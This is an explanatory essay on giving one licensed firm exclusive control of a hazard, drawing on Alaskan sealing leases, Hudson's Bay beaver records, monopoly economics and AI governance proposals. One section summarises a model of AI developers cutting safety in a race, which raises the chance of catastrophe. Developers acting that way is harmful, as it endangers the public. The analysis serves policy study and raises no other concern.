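# Giving one licensed firm control of a hazardous capability

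## What it means to put one licensed firm in charge of a hazard

An exclusive licence gives its holder the legal right to do something the law forbids everyone else to do. Governments have granted such licences for centuries, in trades as varied as fur, liquor and dynamite, usually for a fixed number of years and with duties attached. Some of these trades could hurt people outside them. A government that lacked the staff, money or will to run such a trade itself would hand it to one company and ask for restraint, safe handling or steady supply in return. A few writers now propose a similar bargain for the most capable AI systems.

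The licensor is the public authority that grants the licence, and the licensee is the firm that holds it. A hazardous capability is a resource, substance or technology whose use can seriously harm people who are not party to the transaction. Dynamite is an obvious example. A herd of fur seals also counts, because hunters who kill too many animals deprive other people, including people not yet born, of the living they would have made from the herd.

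### The parts of the bargain

In 1870, three years after buying Alaska from Russia, the United States leased the Alaska Commercial Company the right to hunt seals on St Paul and St George, two islands in the Bering Sea. The law behind the lease, reproduced in GovInfo's *The Territories*, contains every part of the arrangement.

Criminal penalties protected the company's exclusive right. Anyone who killed a seal there without its authority risked a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison and the loss of the ship, though the islanders, the Unangan (Aleut), could still take some seals for food, clothing and boats. In exchange for this right, the company agreed to take at most 75,000 seals a year on St Paul and 25,000 on St George, to hunt only in four named months and without firearms, and to spare females and animals under a year old. According to the National Library of Medicine's *1870*,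 the lease also obliged the company to hire the islanders and provide them with food, housing and education.

The lease ran for twenty years. The law set a minimum payment of $50,000 a year plus $2 a skin, and the company agreed to $55,000 and $2.62½, according to a report of the U.S. House of Representatives. A Treasury agent and three assistants carried out inspections, and the law barred them from any share in the lease or its profits. The Secretary of the Treasury could end the lease on "full and satisfactory proof" of a breach. As a lesser penalty, a company that knowingly exceeded its quota lost every skin it had taken that year.

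These parts can vary independently. *Concessions for infrastructure* (Kerf, Gray and colleagues, 1998) is a World Bank guide to contracts under which a firm provides a service such as water or rail. It describes a Venezuelan telephone concession that ran for 30 years but was exclusive for only nine. It also notes that French water companies seldom lose their contracts when the term ends and the local government invites new bids. So a fixed term gives the licensor a chance to replace the firm, but it is weak evidence that the licensor will.

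A government that collects payments from its licensee can lose money by limiting what the licensee does. The sealing law let the Treasury lower the quota to protect the herd, with a matching cut in rent. A dispute over that clause reached the Supreme Court under the next lease, which the North American Commercial Company took in 1890. The United States had held the 1893 kill to 7,500 seals under an agreement with Britain. The Court's opinion, which Justia publishes, treated the power to protect the species as one that the company had accepted with the lease. The Court reduced the fixed rent in proportion, from $60,000 for a maximum of 100,000 seals to $4,500, and left the charges on each skin unchanged. Those charges came to $9.62½ a skin, so the government also gave up that money on every seal it spared.

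### External harm and monopoly rent

External harm is damage that falls on people other than the firm and its customers, so it does not appear in the firm's accounts. Suppose a fireworks maker stores its powder beside a row of houses. A blast wall would cost £10,000 a year. Without it, there is a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of an explosion that does £5 million of damage to the houses, or £50,000 a year on average. The wall is well worth building for the street as a whole, but if the neighbours cannot make the firm pay for the damage, the firm saves £10,000 a year by not building it.

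Monopoly rent is the profit a firm earns above the normal return because the law or some other barrier keeps rivals out. Suppose several ferries cross a river, and competition holds fares down until each owner earns about what the same money and work would earn elsewhere, say £40,000 a year. The town then licenses one ferry and bans the rest. Its owner raises fares and makes £100,000 a year. The extra £60,000 is monopoly rent, which passengers pay through higher fares. The town can use this rent to bargain, because the owner would accept up to £60,000 a year in new duties or fees rather than lose the licence.

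The sealing case shows roughly how a real licensor and licensee divided such money. The trial court found that a sealskin sold for about $24 in 1893, and that on a catch of 20,000 the company would have owed the government $12.62½ a skin. The company would have had to cover wages, shipping and its obligations to the islanders from the remaining $11.37½. Its share of the rent would have been whatever was left after those costs and a normal profit.

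### Four arrangements that resemble it

**Ordinary licensing** is open to everyone who qualifies, so it gives no firm an exclusive right. A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant in the United States needs a licence, which comes with conditions and inspection. But according to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), the law directs the regulator to issue such licences "on a nonexclusive basis". Drug approval is similar in that a second company with a safe and effective medicine can also enter the market.

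The line between ordinary licensing and exclusive control can blur, because any licence shuts out those who lack one. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that broadcasting licences came to protect the businesses holding them more than the public. He was answering a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Altman proposed ordinary licensing, with no limit on the number of holders, but a standard that only two or three firms can afford to meet has some of the same effects as such a limit. The EU's directive on concession contracts defines an "exclusive right" as one that limits an activity to a single operator and a "special right" as one that limits it to two or more.

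Under **state ownership**, there is no outside licensee. In the 1893 season, Treasury agents took the 7,500 seals themselves, while the company helped select the animals and received the skins. Because the government was running the hunt that year, it would have had no licence to revoke if its agents had broken the rules. A state-owned company with its own licence is an intermediate case. It can lose the licence, but the public that imposed the penalty also bears the loss.

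A **patent** gives its holder only the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, according to the US patent office (USPTO). Unlike an exclusive licence, it does not include permission to act, so the inventor of a new explosive may hold a patent and still need a permit to mix the first batch. Once a patent expires, anyone may use the invention, subject to other patents and laws, whereas a government whose exclusive licence expires can grant it again or close the activity.

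A **regulated utility**, such as a water company, comes closest to this arrangement, since it often has an exclusive territory, duties, a term and an inspector. The usual reason for its exclusivity, however, is cost rather than hazard. Water supply is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can provide it more cheaply than two or more. Kerf and colleagues mention the rival companies that laid parallel water pipes in nineteenth-century Britain, which was wasteful but not dangerous. The main duty also tends to differ, since governments usually want a water company to reach more households, whereas they wanted the sealing company to leave most of the herd alone. Some of the tools can be used for both, such as franchise bidding, in which firms compete for the licence instead of in the market.

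### The historical cases

The cases below differ in how dangerous the activity was and how much power the licensee had. One licensee, the University of Mississippi, was not a commercial firm but held the same kind of sole right.

| Case | Dates | Activity under licence | What the state wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1600–1858 | English trade with Asia (until 1833); rule over Indian territory (until 1858) | Trade and revenue without running either itself |
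| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670–1870 | Trade, chiefly in beaver, in the lands draining into Hudson Bay | A share of the fur trade and a route to the Pacific |
| Gothenburg liquor company, Sweden | From 1865 | Retail sale of spirits in the town | Less drunkenness |
| Alaska Commercial Company, then North American Commercial Company | 1870–1890, then 1890–1910 | Taking fur seals on St Paul and St George | Revenue and a lasting herd |
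| Dynamite concession, South African Republic (Transvaal) | From 1887 | Making and selling explosives | A local explosives industry |
| University of Mississippi | 1968–2021 | Growing cannabis for research | A supply for studies, with no leakage |
| United States Enrichment Corporation (private from 1998) | 1994–2013 | Buying diluted uranium from Russian warheads as US agent | Less weapons material in Russia |

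### Operating, choosing users, and ruling

A licence may carry any of three rights, and much of the disagreement over exclusive licences depends on which of them a government has granted.

The right to operate lets the licensee carry out the hazardous activity itself. The University of Mississippi had little more than this right. It grew the cannabis, and federal agencies decided which researchers received it. The right to choose users lets the licensee decide who else may have the product, and on what terms. The right to rule lets it make and enforce rules for other people, including those who buy nothing from it. The East India Company held that right on the largest scale, with its own courts, taxes and army.

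Delegated governance means leaving a private body to decide who may do what, and on what terms, when a public authority would otherwise decide. Only the right to choose users and the right to rule fit this definition. A licensee that has only the right to operate may be rich and careless, but it decides nothing on the public's behalf. Choosing users counts as governance because the licence is exclusive. A customer refused by one shop can go to another, but if the only lawful supplier of dynamite refuses to sell to a mine, the mine is in effect banned from using it.

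Governments do not always keep these rights apart when they draft a licence. The sealing lease was mainly a right to operate, and the Treasury kept several decisions for itself, including the islanders' pay for the seal harvest, which it set at 50 cents a skin in 1893. Yet the same law made it an offence to kill seals "without authority of the lessees", so whether a hunt was legal could depend on the company's consent. The company also had a duty to house, feed and school the islanders. Whatever its licence says, a company that provides nearly everything in a remote settlement has a good deal of power over the people who live there.

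### Several certifiers instead of one licensee

A government can delegate governance to several licensed bodies instead of one. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license competing private bodies to write safety and security standards for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit. In return, it would receive a safe harbour, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

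Ball's certifiers would not build AI systems, so they would not judge their own work, as a sole licensee with power to make rules may well do. Developers could decline to join and keep working under ordinary liability law, whereas under an exclusive licence every other firm has to stop. A developer unhappy with its certifier could also move to another.

The obvious danger of that freedom to move is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. As a remedy, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a negligent certifier's licence, every developer under that certifier loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. He concedes that this is blunt. It may also be hard to use, because a commission would probably hesitate to strip protection from most of an industry at once, and a large enough certifier could count on that hesitation. Competition among certifiers would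 then have recreated something like the problem of the single licensee.

California has adopted part of the idea. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the source of the bill. The law does not require developers to hire an auditor, and it omits the safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers therefore have less reason to volunteer for audits than they would under Ball's plan, but people harmed by an AI system keep their right to sue.

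## Why one firm might be safer than many

A government that licenses only one firm gives up the usual benefits of competition, such as low prices and plentiful supply. This might still be worthwhile if the product is dangerous. A sole seller tends to sell less, and it has no rivals to race for a shared resource. There are also fewer places where a disaster could start with one firm than with five, and a firm with a valuable licence has more to lose from an accident. Each of these arguments depends on premises that are true for only some hazards.

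### A monopolist sells less

Competing firms sell too much of a product that harms third parties, because neither the firms nor their customers pay for the damage. A monopoly would sell less. Economists normally count this as the main fault of monopoly, but here it may offset the overselling. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, applied this idea to criminal markets, where a single syndicate would supply less than competing gangs. He also argued that police can watch a few groups more cheaply than many, which is equally true of inspectors in a lawful trade.

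The output argument depends on the premises that every unit sold does the same external harm, h, that firms seek profit and charge all buyers one price, and that the law actually keeps other sellers out. Suppose buyers take Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q pounds, so they buy 80 units at £20 and 40 at £60. Each unit costs £20 to make.

Under competition, firms undercut one another until the price falls to £20, and they sell 80 units. A monopolist earns P − 20 on each unit, so its profit is (80 − Q)Q, or 80Q − Q². Profit is highest when 80 − 2Q = 0, so the firm sells 40 units at £60 each. It stops there because selling one more unit would mean lowering the price of all the others.

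The best quantity for society includes every unit that a buyer values at more than its cost plus its harm. The last such unit satisfies 100 − Q = 20 + h, so the best quantity is 80 − h. The loss from selling any other amount is half the square of the difference between that amount and 80 − h.

| External harm per unit | Best quantity | Loss under competition (80 sold) | Loss under monopoly (40 sold) |
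|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 70 | £50 | £450 |
| £40 | 40 | £800 | £0 |
| £60 | 20 | £1,800 | £200 |

Monopoly is better for society than competition when the harm exceeds £20. At £10, the monopolist sells too little, and competition would be better. At £40, it happens to sell the right amount. At £60, it sells too much, though it still does much less damage than competing firms would. Once the harm reaches £80, the best quantity is zero, but the monopolist still sells 40 units.

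Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, uses the same model for beer, with figures a tenth of the size. He points out that a government can correct a monopoly that is too strict by allowing more firms. If each licensee in the example above chooses its own output and takes the others' as given, n licensees sell a total of 80n/(n + 1) units, so seven would sell 70, which is the best total when the harm is £10. A government cannot correct a monopoly that is too lax in the same way, because removing the only firm would close the trade.

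A tax does not have this limitation. If the government charges competing firms £h a unit, the price rises to 20 + h and sales fall to 80 − h, which is the best quantity for any harm up to £80. A cap on total sales of 80 − h has the same effect. The government needs to know h to set either one, but it also needs to know h to judge whether a monopoly would help. When h is £40, the tax raises £1,600, exactly the profit the monopolist would have made. The tax and the monopoly then protect outsiders equally well, and the only difference is whether the government or the monopolist gets the money.

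A government can also tax or cap a sole licensee, but the tax should be lower than for competing firms because a monopolist already restricts its sales. If each unit causes £60 of harm, a tax of £60 per unit would cut the monopolist's sales to 10 units, when the best quantity is 20. A tax of £40 per unit would bring sales to 20.

Hemel agrees that a tax is better and defends monopoly only where politics rules a tax out. Producers and their customers know what a tax would cost them and can organise against it, but few of the people it would save from drunk drivers know they would benefit, so they don't organise for it. The merging firms will campaign for a merger, and US competition authorities can allow it without a new law. Hemel thinks the Justice Department missed a chance to let beer prices rise in 2016, when it made Anheuser-Busch InBev sell SABMiller's American business as a condition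 of buying the rival brewer. He cites an estimate that beer did about 58 cents of harm to others per drink in 1998. He finds the case for a cigarette monopoly weaker because cigarette taxes had already risen steeply.

This defence is harder to apply to an exclusive licence. Creating one usually takes a law, and a legislature that can ban every firm but one can probably also pass a tax. Hemel raises the same doubt about new state-run monopolies, since the producers and consumers who would oppose a tax would oppose them too. But a private firm that expects to win the licence would lobby for it, so the politics are not identical. A tax is least practical in Buchanan's own example, because a government can hardly tax extortion.

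The premises may also fail. If the monopolist can charge each buyer the most that buyer will pay, it can serve one more customer without cutting the price of its other sales, so it sells 80 units, as many as competing firms would. Jürgen Backhaus, replying to Buchanan in 1979, pointed out that a large criminal organisation might have lower costs and so supply more crime. In the example above, a monopolist whose costs fell from £20 to zero would sell 50 units instead of 40. Hemel answers that lower costs are a gain in themselves. At a harm of £40, that gain outweighs the damage from the ten extra units, but it might not with a more harmful product.

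Even when a monopoly sells the right amount, buyers pay for the improvement through higher prices. Hemel imagines a society in which poor people drink beer, rich people own the only brewery, and drunk drivers injure both groups equally. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the monopoly lowers total welfare, even though it raises the total measured in dollars.

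For many of the hazards in this history, however, the weakest premise is that each unit does the same harm. One badly stored crate of dynamite can do more damage than a thousand that a mine uses properly. A licensee that sells half as much dynamite as competing firms would, but stores it carelessly, may make the public less safe.

### A sole owner has no one to race

Fish in the open sea belong to whoever catches them. A crew that leaves a fish to breed usually leaves it for another crew, so no one gains by holding back. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to this lack of ownership. Because nobody charges rent for good fishing grounds, as a landowner can for good land, new boats keep arriving until the profit is gone.

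Suppose a boat costs £20,000 a year to run. Once the fish stock has adjusted to a fleet of N boats, each boat lands fish worth £1,000 × (100 − N) a year. Under open access, boats keep joining until there are 80 of them, each landing £20,000 of fish and making no profit. A sole owner would take account of how each new boat reduces the others' catch, and would run 40 boats, each landing £60,000 of fish. The smaller fleet lands £2.4 million of fish a year, against £1.6 million for the larger one, at half the cost, and leaves more fish in the sea.

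The argument therefore holds only if one user's catch leaves less for everyone else and the owner can keep others away. The owner must also care about the future, as Scott (1955) argued in *The Fishery*. *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005) explains that Scott showed that, under Gordon's assumptions, a sole owner interested only in the current season would do the same as an open-access fleet. The main damage from overfishing comes after the season, because fewer fish are left to breed. An owner with a longer horizon treats the stock as capital and considers the return from leaving fish in the water. Gordon accepted the correction and restated it in a paper the next year.

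An owner who treats the stock as capital makes more by catching the animals and banking the proceeds if they multiply more slowly than money earns interest. Suppose a herd worth £100,000 grows by 3% a year and the interest rate is 8%. The owner can harvest £3,000 of animals a year forever, or kill the whole herd and collect £8,000 a year in interest. Slow-breeding animals such as whales are especially at risk. The mathematician Colin Clark set out this problem in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973).

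Most herds grow by a larger percentage each year when they are smaller and food is plentiful, so the owner may stop harvesting before the last animal is gone. In a common model, a herd of x animals on land that can support K of them grows by gx(1 − x/K) a year, where g is the growth rate of a very small herd. If the price is constant and catching the animals costs nothing, the most profitable herd size is K/2 × (1 − r/g), where r is the interest rate. If the land can support 100,000 animals, g is 10% and r is 5%, the owner keeps 25,000. A herd of 50,000 would give the largest yearly harvest. If the interest rate reaches 10%, the owner keeps none. In practice, the last animals are often hard to find, and the cost of finding them protects some of them.

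A licence also falls short of ownership because it ends. In its final season, a licensee that does not expect renewal is in the position of Scott's short-sighted owner. It gains nothing from the animals it spares, because its successor or the government will have the use of them. The quota in the American sealing lease guarded against this by binding the company equally in every year of the term. A longer licence would have given the company more reason to look after the herd, but would also have made the company harder to replace.

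Governments can also stop a race without choosing a single winner. The Northeast Fisheries Science Center, a US government research body, notes that coastal states responded to depleted fisheries mainly by limiting the number of boats or assigning catch quotas to individual fishermen. A fisherman with a guaranteed share of the catch doesn't need to reach the fish first. The center examined sole ownership because it thought governments had largely overlooked it. Its definition included common property as well as private ownership, so a village that controls its own waters can count as a sole owner.

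A government that licenses one firm has only one set of books to check, whereas quotas require it to count every boat's catch. This is an advantage where the government has few staff, as it did on the sealing islands. The Hudson's Bay Company's beaver records, discussed in the next section, help test whether a sole buyer of furs actually conserved the animals. The argument is weak for a hazard such as dynamite, because there is no shared stock to preserve.

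### Fewer firms mean fewer chances of disaster

Suppose each firm in a trade has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one catastrophe is enough to ruin everyone. If each firm's risk is p and the firms' accidents are independent, the chance that all n firms avoid a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For five firms at 2% each, that chance is 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single firm.

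That comparison holds only if the sole firm is as careful as each of the five. A careless monopolist with a 10% risk is slightly more dangerous than all five together. The sole firm may also have to do the work of five, which could mean more shifts, more deliveries and larger stores of dangerous material. If risk rises in proportion to the amount of work, closing four firms and moving their work to the fifth reduces the risk by almost nothing. Having fewer firms does reduce the risk when each firm adds a risk of its own, such as another laboratory to break into or another set of managers who might take a reckless decision.

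Cutting the number of firms does little good when they share most of their weaknesses. If all five firms buy the same faulty valve, and nothing else is likely to cause a disaster, they fail together or not at all, and the risk for the whole industry is 2%, the same as for one firm. Real industries probably fall between this case and full independence, because firms hire from the same universities and copy one another's methods but also make their own mistakes. Several firms may also find different ways to improve safety, which the others can copy, while a sole firm has fewer examples to learn from.

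Exclusivity also does not make a risky activity safe over the long term. A sole licensee with a 2% risk each year has about a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe during a twenty-year licence. Five such firms would together have about an 87% chance. If the catastrophe is bad enough, both figures are unacceptable, and the government would have to lower the annual risk or forbid the activity.

A catastrophe can also result from a deliberate, well-meant act rather than an accident. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give an example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread.

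The unilateralist's curse arises when several people all want a good outcome, any of them can take an action alone, and each has to estimate whether it would help or do harm. The person who acts will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, and if the action is harmful, that estimate is likely to be wrong. The more people who could act, the further from the truth the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

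Suppose that releasing a new product would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each firm estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the product if its estimate is above zero. A single firm releases the product about 16% of the time. If five firms make independent estimates, at least one releases it about 58% of the time.

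With a sole licensee, the chance of release falls back to 16%, but requiring a majority vote among the five firms would cut it to about 3%, because at least three would have to make the same mistake. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly recommend that people in this position give weight to what the rest of the group would decide instead of following only their own judgement. A licensing government could write that into law by requiring several independent reviewers to approve a release. Without such a panel, a single firm avoids the unilateralist's curse but loses the benefit of other opinions.

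If every reviewer can veto a release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the public will miss some products that would have helped. An exclusive licence can have the same result, since its holder may refuse a safe and useful release that any competitor would have made.

### What a race does to caution

In the calculations above, each firm's level of care stayed the same however many rivals it had. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman drop that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system.

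Each team has a skill between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams and ranges from 0 (a team is equally happy whoever succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is no better than a disaster).

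Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all n teams have settled on the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth es to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its victory would now be more dangerous by d. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so the teams settle on s = μ/(en), or on full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

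The number of teams affects the last part of this balance. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own unlikely victory more dangerous. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, two teams competing take full precautions and there is no disaster. When there are four teams, they choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and with ten teams the chance is 80%. A single team would have no reason to give up any safety because it would have no race to win.

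Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in this example each learn their own skill but not the other's, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 56%, because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to cut corners. With private knowledge and very low enmity, however, adding a team can slightly reduce the risk. At an enmity level of e = 0.1, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two and can be more cautious.

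These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, losing teams can do no harm, caution always slows a team down, and no government sets a minimum level of safety. An enforceable minimum would do for this race what a tax does for output, because no team could gain by going below it, however many rivals it had. An exclusive licence also has to be enforceable. If an unlicensed or foreign team continues in secret, the licensee is still in a race and may know less about its rival than before. The later section on licensing a single developer discusses how well the model fits real AI companies.

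### A valuable licence is something to lose

A reckless firm may be risking its own future profits. Charter value is the present value of the monopoly rent a licensee expects to earn while its licence lasts. The ferry owner in the previous section earned £60,000 a year in monopoly rent, and twenty years of that rent are worth about £748,000 today at an interest rate of 5%. Suppose that skipping an inspection would save the owner £20,000 but bring a 5% chance of losing the licence. The expected loss is about £37,000, so the owner pays for the inspection.

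The argument works only if an accident or breach puts the licence at real risk. If the town has no other ferry and everyone knows the town won't close this one, the £748,000 is no deterrent. The licence must also have time left to run. Two years before it expires, the remaining rent is worth about £112,000, so a 5% risk of losing it costs less than £6,000, and skipping the inspection pays. A good chance of renewal would restore some of the incentive.

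The best-known evidence comes from banking. The US government insures bank deposits, and for decades it charged every bank the same rate, however risky its lending. A bank that took big risks could keep the gains and leave part of any loss to the insurer. Yet bank failures were rare for a generation after the Second World War and did not exceed a hundred a year until the second half of the 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley suggested that limits on competition had once made bank charters too valuable to put at risk, and that their value fell as states let rivals in.

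Keeley tested this idea on large American bank holding companies, using data from the early 1970s to 1986. As a proxy for market power, he used the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets, estimated from its share price, to their book value. He found that this ratio fell when states relaxed their limits on where banks could expand. Banks with higher ratios held more capital for their size, which gave them more protection against losses. They also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit. Amounts above $100,000 were uninsured in the 1980s, so buyers of these certificates had good reason to demand higher interest from risky banks.

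The finding about interest rates is more persuasive than the one about capital. A bank's share price is used to calculate both its market power and its capital, so some of the link between them could be purely arithmetic. Good management could also explain part of the pattern, since a well-run bank may have both a high share price and safe loans. The changes in state law help separate the effect of competition from that of management, because they altered competition for many banks at once, however well each was run. But states may have changed their laws when their banks were already in difficulty.

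John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló challenged the reasoning behind such results in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). In their model, the borrowers choose how much risk to take, rather than the bank as in earlier models, and a bank with few competitors charges them more interest. Suppose a business borrows £100 and can pick a safe project that returns £130 or a gamble with an even chance of returning £150 or nothing. If it has to repay £105, the safe project leaves it with £25, and the gamble leaves it with £22.50 on average. If it has to repay £115, the safe project leaves it with £15, and the gamble £17.50 on average. The higher interest rate makes the gamble the better choice for the borrower, so the bank's loans become riskier even though the bank itself is no more reckless.

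Their paper shows that monopoly rent can increase risk through the customers who pay it, though the argument is theoretical and so does not refute Keeley's data. An exclusive licence for a dangerous product could have a similar effect. A mine that faces a monopoly price for good dynamite might use a cheaper explosive that is more likely to go off by accident. Deaths in the mines could then rise even if the licensee were very careful with its own factory.

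Charter value also has to be large enough relative to the damage the firm could do. Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), showed that a firm takes too little care when the harm it might do exceeds its assets, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an explosion at a powder factory would do £100 million of damage, and a £500,000 wall would reduce the chance of one this year from 2% to 1%. The wall prevents £1 million of expected damage, so it is worth building. But a firm with £30 million in assets would save only £300,000 in expected losses, so it will not build the wall.

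An exclusive licence can close that gap. If the firm also holds a licence worth £40 million and would lose it after an explosion, it has £70 million at stake. Cutting the risk of an explosion by one percentage point now saves the firm an expected £700,000, so it builds the wall. But if the explosion would do £10 billion of damage, the same cut in risk is worth £100 million to the public and still only £700,000 to the firm. For the firm to have as much at stake as the public, the licence would have to be worth nearly £10 billion, which at 5% interest means about £500 million of monopoly rent every year. The firm's customers would pay that rent whether or not an explosion ever happened.

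## Beaver and fur seals under exclusive rights

Two fur trades can be used to test the previous section's argument that a sole owner has reason to spare animals that competing hunters would kill. The Hudson's Bay Company bought beaver in northern Canada under a royal charter of 1670. From 1870 to 1910, two American companies successively held the lease for sealing on St Paul and St George, the main islands of the Pribilof group. Both trades had serious rivals in some places and years and hardly any in others, so it is possible to compare how the animals fared.

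### Beaver around three trading posts

Charles II's charter gave the company the exclusive right to trade in and colonise all the land whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. The University of Oxford's *The Hudson's Bay Company* (2019) describes how the company built posts on the shore and waited each spring for people to bring furs.

The company depended on Indigenous people for almost everything inland. Hunters caught the beaver in autumn and winter, and traders, often middlemen from other communities, carried the pelts to the coast. Indigenous people also supplied the posts with fish and fowl, and did part of the processing by wearing the pelts. After a year or more of wear, a pelt lost its stiff outer hairs, leaving the soft underfur that hatters made into felt. The charter shut out other English traders, but French traders ignored it, and Cree hunters did not have to sell to the company.

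In *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay* (1993), the economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis compared the areas around three of the company's posts from 1700 to 1763. French traders competed for furs around Fort Albany and York Factory, but not around Fort Churchill.

Nobody counted beaver in the eighteenth century. Carlos and Lewis had the company's accounts of the pelts it received each year, and they calculated what those harvests would have done to a herd that grew according to the equation

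F(X) = aX − bX²

This is the previous section's herd model in another form. X is the number of beaver, F(X) is the herd's yearly growth without hunting, a is the growth rate of a very small herd, and b is a/K, where K is the most beaver the land can support. With hunting, the herd changes each year by F(X) − H, where H is the harvest, so one can calculate its size year by year from an assumed starting herd. Carlos and Lewis took a and K largely from studies of modern beaver and Ontario field reports of beaver density.

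Suppose the land can support 100,000 beaver and a is 0.2, so b is 0.000002. A herd of 50,000 adds 10,000 − 5,000 = 5,000 animals a year, the most that any herd on this land can add. Hunters can therefore take 5,000 a year from it forever. If they take 6,000, the herd shrinks by 1,000 in the first year and by slightly more each year after that, because a smaller herd adds fewer young. It falls below 25,000 within twenty years. The trading post still receives 6,000 pelts a year throughout, so its returns are a poor guide to the herd until the decline is well advanced. This is why the two economists needed a simulation.

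A later survey by Carlos and Lewis gives the returns at the two posts with French competition.

| Post | Period | Beaver skins a year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Albany | 1700–1720 | 19,000 |
| Fort Albany | 1720 to late 1740s | 14,000 |
| Fort Albany | 1748–1749 | 23,000 |
| Fort Albany | 1756 | under 6,000 |
| Fort Albany | 1770 | 3,600 |
| York Factory | 1720s | 35,000 |
| York Factory | 1730–1731 | 55,600 |
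| York Factory | 1732–1739 | 31,000 |
| York Factory | 1740–1743 | 34,300 |
| York Factory | 1746–1749 | 25,000 |
| York Factory | 1750s | 18,000 |
| York Factory | 1760s | 15,500 |

In the simulations, beaver populations stayed until the 1730s near the size that gives the largest lasting harvest, then fell to about half that size. In the example above, that would be a drop from 50,000 beaver to 25,000, which would cut the lasting harvest from 5,000 a year to 3,750.

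The company caused much of this by paying hunters more for furs. Carlos and Lewis built an index of the European goods that hunters received for their furs. At Fort Albany the index stayed close to 70 from 1713 to 1731, then jumped to 81 in 1732, when the French trader La Vérendrye arrived in the region. At York Factory the jump came in 1738, when he set up a post in its hinterland. Hunters responded to better prices by trapping more, and spent much of the extra income on cloth, tobacco and other luxuries.

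At Churchill, the company was the only buyer. Carlos and Lewis (1999), in *Property Rights, Competition and Depletion in the Eighteenth-Century Canadian Fur Trade*, found that the company raised the prices it paid there very little as fur prices rose in Europe, and that the beaver stock was "maintained". Their earlier study found that the stock declined around all three posts but was overharvested around only two. These findings are compatible, since even the most careful owner of an untouched herd would reduce it for a while. In the example, hunters get the largest lasting harvest by reducing the herd from 100,000 animals to 50,000.

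### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three posts are a very small sample, and they differed in more than the competition they faced. Churchill lies farther north than the other two, near the edge of the forest, and many of its suppliers were Chipewyan (Dene) rather than Cree. The French may have stayed away from Churchill because it was hard to reach or had fewer good furs, and either could also have affected how hard people hunted there.

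The timing suggests that competition made the company pay more, although European demand gave it room to do so. A beaver skin sold in London for about 5 shillings in 1713 and more than 9 in 1729, yet the index at Fort Albany hardly moved in those years. It rose when a French rival appeared.

Scott Stephen (2012) raises a more serious objection in his review of the pair's book *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*. He doubts that the number of furs sold to the company reliably tracks the number of animals trapped, and he points out that the French share of the trade is an estimate. If hunters took more of their furs to the French in the 1750s, the company's returns would have fallen even if the beaver population had not. The brief recovery at Fort Albany in the early 1760s, when war had disrupted the French trade, fits this explanation. But the low returns at the end of that decade do not fit it well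 unless the Montreal merchants who took over from the French quickly diverted just as many furs.

In another review of *Commerce by a Frozen Sea*, Theodore Binnema (2012) criticized the book for wrongly stating that beaver have no significant predators apart from people, but he judged that its findings agree with other recent research. The simulated population sizes are probably much less certain than the general decline.

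### Why the company helped to deplete its own supply

The 1999 study found that the company's prices at all three posts were consistent with maximising its long-run profit. On that reading, its managers were not short-sighted at Fort Albany and York Factory. If each beaver spared this year becomes 1.2 beaver next year, a sole buyer can expect to buy all 1.2. But if French traders will buy half of what the hunters bring in, the company can expect only 0.6, so it does better to buy the one beaver now.

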